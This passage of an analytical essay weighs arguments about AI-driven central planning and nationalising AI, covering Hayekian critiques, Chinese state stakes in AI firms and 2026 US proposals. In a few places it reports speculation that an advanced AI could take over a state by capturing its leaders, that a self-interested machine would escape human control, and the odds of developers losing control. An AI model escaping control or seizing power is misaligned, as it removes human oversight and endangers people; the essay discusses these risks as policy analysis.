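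This shows that decisions should be spread out, but the state could still own everything. It could run a thousand bakeries, let each try its own recipe and close the ones that fail. Bennett and Welsh answer that innovation takes disobedience, because somebody has to be free to try what the people in charge think is a mistake. A state bakery can experiment only as far as the state allows. Private firms also need permission from investors or banks, but they can ask many of them.

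Bennett and Welsh allow an exception for cases where one failure could be as bad as everyone failing, such as access to a button that ends the world. Feng puts advanced AI in that category when he compares it with nuclear weapons. Bennett and Welsh's case for distributed control therefore addresses his claims about planning but not his comparison with weapons.

The same article also describes AI as a mimic that needs thousands of examples and fails on anything new. That was a common view of machine learning in 2022, but it doesn't fit systems that can complete two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. This doesn't affect the argument about trial and error, which assumes the best AI imaginable. Newer research gives that argument some support. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which AI agents bid virtual money for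 the chance to act, and gradually specialise. The researchers found market-like rules useful for coordinating machines, with no human buyers or sellers involved.

Brin argues from history that planned economies hit a "wall" at each stage of development. Soviet planners succeeded in building steelworks, dams and railways in the 1930s, but by the 1950s they could not produce a refrigerator that people wanted. Japan's planners and industrial groups got past that stage but failed with services in the 1980s. China's leaders, whose achievements Brin calls "epic", expect AI to get them past the next wall. Brin expects them to hit it because rulers who silence critics feed their computers bad information.

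Two cases are not much of a pattern, and the Soviet case is more useful because Japan had private companies and market prices throughout. An official can weigh steel, but a refrigerator's owner finds out whether it is any good, and the factory has no reason to report it. Better AI could collect complaints from millions of owners, but it would not make anyone act on them.

### Taking AI planning seriously

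Robson and Tosi treat Acemoglu as an ally of Feng because Acemoglu asked whether Hayek would accept central planning if planners had vastly more computing power. But in Project Syndicate, Acemoglu dismisses AI socialism as a "superficial critique of Hayek". He doubts that a machine could match the market's calculations, and if one did, he would worry about the power it gave the central authority. He points out that when about five million Ukrainians starved in the early 1930s, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract grain. Acemoglu thinks AI creates another problem for Hayek's admirers, because a few private companies are now centralising information. He shares Feng's concern about concentration but wants regulation to keep decision-making decentralised.

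Brynjolfsson and Hitzig go further towards Feng's position, although they don't cite him and write mostly about firms. They model a head office and a number of local managers, who might run cafés. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, the manager should own the café, because ownership rewards the effort of learning them. If AI can transfer that knowledge to head office, central ownership can be better, since head office can coordinate all the cafés. In their model, central ownership is certain to be better when

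λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is how many head office can handle at once. λ is the factor by which head office's coordination multiplies what a manager's extra effort produces. α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get working alone. With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as productive if head office can handle only five cafés. If AI lets it handle all ten, 1.24 times is enough.

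The formula does not show whether λ is that large, which will vary from one business to another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, such as those that depend on reading a face or on very unusual tastes. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the head office to local businesses. A café owner with AI could do the forecasting that once took a head office, and so might not need one. He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. That doubt matters for Feng's case because the cafés in the model can belong to a chain that still buys its coffee on the open market.

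Parson's thought experiment covers a whole economy, though the body of the paper doesn't mention Feng. Parson rejects having Max, a hypothetical AI planner, set production quantities, and then considers letting it set every price. Max would then need all the information that markets already produce, and would arrive at much the same prices. In the version Parson prefers, buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy for effects on other people. If steel sells for 10 a tonne and making each tonne does 3 worth of damage to a river, the buyer pays 13. Max would also tax away profits that come from monopoly power.

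This is the most plausible proposal for AI planning, and if it worked, it would greatly improve on most countries' pollution taxes. It fits Feng's phrase "planned market economy" fairly well, but it cannot replace market signals because it depends on them and corrects them.

### Can a planner discover anything?

Defenders of Hayek think arguments about computing miss his point. Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that some economic knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. A company finds out what its product is worth by offering it for sale, at the risk of losing money, so an AI cannot collect this information in advance. Boettke and Candela see the new proposals as Lange's old proposal with more powerful computers.

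Heng-fu Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, makes a similar case against Acemoglu and against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. He accepts that AI strengthens planning within firms, platforms and governments, but he distinguishes prediction from discovery, and simulated prices from prices that people have paid with their own money. The AI company Thinking Machines has also sided with Hayek. A post on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2026) quotes it as saying that planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held.

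In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood argue against Boettke and Candela that advances in computing affect whether planning is feasible. They have a point, since a planner can experiment as well as calculate. Max could encourage firms to try new products by offering them slightly better prices, and watch what people buy. Discovery requires real customers who can refuse to buy and somebody who loses out when they do, but it doesn't strictly require private ownership. Feng's "feedback loops" could include both, but he would have to say who can refuse a state plan and what the state loses when they do.

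### Planning in governments and in firms

Neither Feng nor the three replies that name him give an example of a government that has replaced prices with AI planning. Feng presents China as the country best placed to do this, but the Chinese system he describes has a market and large private companies. Brin says that Chinese planners had been using computer models for a decade by 2018, but that falls far short of abolishing prices. The Conversable Economist quotes Jack Ma's prediction that planning would grow over the next three decades.

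Parson mentions two earlier experiments that briefly looked promising. Soviet planners tried mathematical optimisation during the thaw after Stalin's death, and Salvador Allende's government in Chile built a computer system called Cybersyn under the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer. Both ended for political reasons, Chile's with the 1973 coup, before anyone could tell whether they worked, so they are not evidence for or against Feng's case.

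Planning inside firms has a much longer record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its system was generating restocking orders for each store. AI has had less success running a business alone. In Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, a language model made every key decision for a small shop, which failed to make a profit. Newer models might do better.

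Walmart shows that central planning can work on a very large scale when the planner has good data. But Walmart doesn't have to work out what a tin of soup should cost to make, because soup companies compete to supply it. Its customers can also shop elsewhere, so it soon loses sales if it plans badly. If a state nationalised Walmart, it would gain an excellent planning system that still needed other companies' prices to work. If it also nationalised the soup companies, steelworks and tin mines, it would need another way to tell which of them was wasting tin.

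## State ownership, political power and surveillance

Feng's comparison of AI with nuclear and biochemical weapons would still hold if his hopes for planning failed, but it does not show that AI would be safer in the state's hands than in private ones.

### The comparison with weapons

Governments keep nuclear warheads for themselves, but many let private companies run nuclear power stations under licence and with regular inspections. Governments decided that no state was a safe owner of biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all have promised not to possess them, under treaties of 1972 and 1993. Feng mentions nuclear and biochemical weapons together, as if a strong state were a safe owner of both.

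AI also differs from a warhead in ways that matter for ownership. A warhead has one purpose and is very hard to make, so a state that guards its enriched uranium has most of the problem under control. A trained AI model is a computer file that thieves can copy and that both hospitals and hackers can use. Advanced chips are the scarce ingredient, and a government can restrict them without owning any AI company. The United States began limiting exports of such chips to China in October 2022. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the effect was modest because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Nationalising OpenAI would not have prevented the stockpiling or the redesign.

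In 2023 the AI strategist Charles Jennings proposed nationalising "key parts of AI" under a body modelled loosely on the US Atomic Energy Commission, according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*. The commission at first owned the country's reactors and nuclear fuel. Congress allowed private reactors in 1954 and broke up the commission in 1974, largely because it was both promoting nuclear power and policing its safety. A state that owned AI would have the same problem, since the officials who ought to stop an unsafe model would work for the government that wanted to use it. Feng does not separate ownership from safety inspection. Jennings has more recently called for government testing and approval of the most advanced systems, which a state can do without owning them.

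The American journalist Spencer Ackerman made Feng's comparison again in October 2026, when *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted with. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), adds that the owners should get nothing for their companies and suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Ackerman credits the idea of nationalisation not to Feng but to several recent books on technology oligarchs, none of which proposed it.

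Ackerman also suspects that the frightening forecasts are meant to inflate share prices, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI as a weapon. If AI really is a weapon, seizing it may be urgent, but if the companies are exaggerating, the state would be taking over overvalued businesses. Feng's comparison also depends on evidence that AI is dangerous, which his essay does not provide.

### Between the oligarchs and the party

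Bennett and Welsh, in Quillette, call Feng's choice between AI oligarchs and a one-party state a false dichotomy, because regulation and competition law can restrain the oligarchs. Their examples are European rights to data privacy and to an explanation of automated decisions, the US Congress's interest in regulating social media after the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen testified, and an Australian draft law to make platforms responsible for what anonymous users post.

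Feng wrote that once robots take the jobs there is "no good alternative but for the state to step in". If "step in" means "own", the existence of regulators is enough to refute this claim. But Bennett and Welsh make Feng's argument too easy to refute by wrongly attributing to him the idea of a revolution of workers and peasants, as Brin also did.

Their examples are also mostly about social media. A right to data privacy does nothing about an AI that can help someone build a weapon. They wrote in 2022 that the "wild west" days of the information age were over, but in September 2026 the White House responded to the most advanced AI by asking companies to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’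 executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The administration was setting up its first system for policing the developers only that autumn, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

So the middle ground exists, but a government has to choose it. Feng would say that Western governments won't, because their law protects property above everything else. The European Union's binding AI Act, passed in 2024, suggests that he is wrong about the West in general but has a better case about the United States.

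Some owners of AI companies share Feng's unease. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI, but he preferred joint governance to control by government alone (Bolt 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). An owner has an interest in preferring joint governance, but it is still a third option besides private and government control, and Feng's essay has no argument against it.

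### Who would check the owner

Brin thinks rule by capitalist owners and rule by a party elite differ only in vocabulary. If he is right, nationalising AI would transfer power from one small group to another that is harder to challenge. People can sue a company, stop buying from it or elect a government that will regulate it. In a one-party state that owned the AI, the owner would also write the regulations and appoint the judges. Brin says such an elite would be "unquestionable". Bennett and Welsh likewise complain that Feng attacks economic monopoly but says nothing about political monopoly, which lets rulers imprison their competitors.

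This is the most damaging objection to Feng's proposal, and his essay doesn't address it. The objection is much weaker against public ownership in a country where voters can remove the people in charge.

Brin also worries that if AI becomes much smarter than its masters, it could easily take over a state in which everyone obeys the leaders, because it would only have to capture those leaders. He would rather divide power among rivals who watch one another, and require everyone to declare openly what they own, including algorithms.

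Competition between AI companies also carries risk. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of an AI. If a single loss would ruin everybody, the chance of ruin is about 18 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for one equally careful state developer. But if the other nine companies can contain a runaway system, competition is safer, because nobody outside a state monopoly could stop its failure.

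Bennett and Welsh make an exception for a button that ends the world, where a single loss is fatal, but they don't say whether advanced AI belongs in that category. If it does, Feng's case for having few developers is strong, and Brin would have to show that a state that silences its critics is about nine times as likely to lose control as a typical company. This could be true, since frightened engineers may not report problems, but a monopoly could also go slowly because it has no competitors.

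Nationalisation would produce one developer in each country that could afford it, rather than a single one overall, and those countries would compete. Feng's own warning about the imperialist wars supports this, because the imperialist powers were states. A Marxist would reply that those states were fighting on behalf of their capitalists, but the Soviet Union and China, which had no capitalists to fight for, clashed over their border in 1969.

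### Cameras, phones and hard rules

Bennett and Welsh think the most sinister thing about current AI is what a one-party state can do with it. Phones let the state track what people click on and whom they write to, and political officers inside technology companies remove posts the party dislikes. People who must weigh every word avoid risky ideas, and talented people leave, so Bennett and Welsh expect the economy to stagnate.

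Feng had discussed surveillance three years earlier, in his Shanghai lecture of 20 April 2019, where he said that AI was making privacy disappear. People give personal information in exchange for free online services, and companies store it, resell it and use it to develop products. The law had not yet settled who owned this data, but companies traded it every day, so in practice it was already property.

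He was more worried about what he called hard rules. His example was the iron railing that divides many Chinese roads. A driver can ignore a law against crossing into the other lane, but not a railing, and the government can put one up without persuading or consulting anyone. Phones impose such rules when the user has to press "agree" or "cancel". Feng objected that companies now write many of the rules people live by, for profit and without going through the legislature.

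This argument about corporate power is better than any in the 2018 essay because it doesn't depend on unemployment or tax avoidance. But a government put up the railing, and if a rule is objectionable because nobody consulted the people it binds, it doesn't matter who wrote it. People also have no way to decline a street camera, while they can at least press "cancel".

Feng did mention street cameras, saying that big Chinese cities had one every 50 metres along their roads, that violent crime had fallen sharply as a result, and that the police could now easily solve cases that used to be difficult. He conceded that this might be unsettling for privacy but did not discuss it further. He gave no crime figures, and violent crime has fallen in many countries with far fewer cameras. Even if the cameras did reduce crime, that would not answer Bennett and Welsh, who object to what else the state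 does with them.

At the end of the lecture, Feng described two possible futures. Companies could rule people's lives through their monopoly on intellectual property, or the state could nationalise data and involve itself deeply in making the rules. In the second case, he said, society might reach communism, now that technology was catching up with planning. Bennett and Welsh later attacked this same two-way choice. Elsewhere in the lecture Feng was more moderate. He wanted stronger outside supervision of business and more self-discipline within it. He also said, unexpectedly for anyone who had read only the essay, that very heavy state involvement in commerce was bad for a healthy socialist market economy.

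The lecture contains a partial answer to Brin, though Feng doesn't mention him. Brin thinks free criticism is the only cure for rulers' delusions. Feng said the internet had undermined the Western assumption that freer discussion leads to better decisions, because people online gather with those who agree with them. That is a weakness of free discussion, but it gives no reason to think a state without critics would decide better.

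Feng blamed capitalism for the danger from AI itself. He argued that once a machine learned self-interest, the first principle of a capitalist society, it would start pursuing its own interests and begin humanity's destruction. This implies that a socialist state could train a safer machine, but Feng also predicted that conscious machines will escape human control, in which case ownership would hardly matter.

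### What China did after 2020

Feng's evidence that a state can control its technology companies was that Alibaba and Tencent did not think themselves beyond social control. His claim fit China better after 2020 than when he made it. Singer and Sheehan, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describe the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a time of minimal regulation and heavy investment. China's leaders apparently decided that the companies needed more control, because they began a crackdown in 2020. Regulators halted the public share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies also took seats on some companies' boards.

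The state did not take the companies over. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, collected the state's shareholdings in the 15 companies that the government had named as national champions in AI, as they stood in December 2024:

| Company | State-owned equity |
|---|---|
| Hikvision (surveillance cameras) | 41.6% |
| Yitu (facial recognition) | 23.72% |
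| Ping An (finance) | 13.43% |
| iFlytek (speech recognition) | 13.25% |
| Qihoo 360 (internet security) | 0.56% |
| Ten others, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei | 0 |

The average is 6.17 per cent. The individual figures are somewhat uncertain, because Cheng and Lim write at one point that the state holds equity in only three of the companies. They also looked mainly at parent companies, while the state often invests in subsidiaries. A fund under China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. These "golden shares" are often only 1 per cent of a business, but they can carry a veto over investment plans and executive appointments.

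A golden share gives the state power over a company but leaves nearly all the profit with private shareholders, which is almost the reverse of what Feng's economic argument requires. If a company makes a profit of 50, a 1 per cent stake entitles the public to 0.5 at most, while officials can block the company's most important decisions.

Cheng and Lim think the Chinese state deliberately avoids owning more because private companies move faster and foreign governments are less suspicious of them. Companies also influence the state. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used his seat on China's top political advisory body to ask for rules that would help self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. In 2022 the city of Wuhan allowed the company to run driverless taxis commercially before China had a law on liability for accidents. Cheng and Lim call the relationship collaborative and "not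 necessarily autocratic". Their evidence also fits a harsher reading. They say companies follow the state's priorities because they are aware of political expectations, and after what happened to Ant, a founder would know those expectations without being told.

Singer and Sheehan show that officials tightened control over AI when they thought China was ahead in the technology and the economy was strong, and loosened it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and growth slowed. A draft regulation of April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee that all training data and output were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected, Baidu lobbied, and the final version was milder. In his argument about weapons, Feng calls for a "strong and stable" guardian, but a government that relaxes its safeguards when it falls behind is responding to competition as a company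 would.

DeepSeek, a private start-up connected to a hedge fund, emerged during the looser period, and its model R1 put China at the global frontier in early 2025. This counts against Bennett and Welsh's prediction of stagnation so far, although DeepSeek succeeded while the state was holding back. Afterwards, the state made DeepSeek a strategic asset without buying it. According to reports that Singer and Sheehan cite, provincial officials began screening the company's potential investors and told recruiters not to approach its staff, and some employees surrendered their passports. Neither study, one with figures to the end of 2024 and the other published in July 2025, reports that any leading AI developer was nationalised.

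Surveillance hasn't required state ownership either. According to Cheng and Lim's figures, the state holds no equity in SenseTime or Megvii, two of the companies that dominated the world market for facial recognition during the crackdown. Cheng and Lim dispute the common view that the state gives such companies unlimited data in return for their help, because contracts and regulations restrict what the companies can do with government data. But those restrictions don't limit the police. In 2025 China was planning digital identity documents that would give companies less information about their users and the government more. This is probably the closest China has come to the nationalised data in Feng's lecture, but it would not restore any privacy to the users.

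### What the United States did by the end of 2026

Public ownership of AI became a serious subject in American politics in June 2026, with interest from both President Trump and Bernie Sanders. Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them. His government already had stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for the new plan, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

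Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much more. His bill, summarised in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Columbia Gorge News reports that the tax would apply to those with annual revenue of $200 million or more. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their voting rights to block harmful decisions. The president would choose its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. Sanders justifies the tax by saying that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, and his announcement doesn't mention Feng.

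The commission is a partial answer to Brin, since it divides control among institutions that voters can change. But the government would still be regulating companies in which it held a stake. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion, so a safety rule that cut the companies' value by 1 per cent would cost the public $70 billion. Abdullahi raises the same conflict of interest over OpenAI's 5 per cent, where the temptation to avoid such rules would be smaller. The promised payments are also uncertain. Sanders expects paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year to give everyone more than $1,000, but the fund would shrink unless it grew by at least that much. Fortune (2026), which called a government stake in leading AI companies "a bailout in a blazer", pointed out that they were losing tens of billions of dollars a year.

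Opponents mostly objected to the concentration of power. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Jason Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but nuclear power brought them too, and the United States owned it at first. Wilkins and Tucker defend public stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits.

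None of this had progressed far by the autumn. Sanders introduced his bill with no listed cosponsors, and at the start of November Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, still described government stakes as something Trump was considering.

Meanwhile the government was putting pressure on AI companies without owning them. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's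 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The argument the majority accepted is close to Feng's. If AI is a weapon, a private company should not decide how the army may use it, and people who distrust AI oligarchs ought to feel some sympathy with the Pentagon. But Anthropic wanted to prevent mass surveillance, which is what Bennett and Welsh fear from a state with AI. It could refuse because the government did not own it, and it could sue the government. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, an employee with the same objection could only have complained or resigned.
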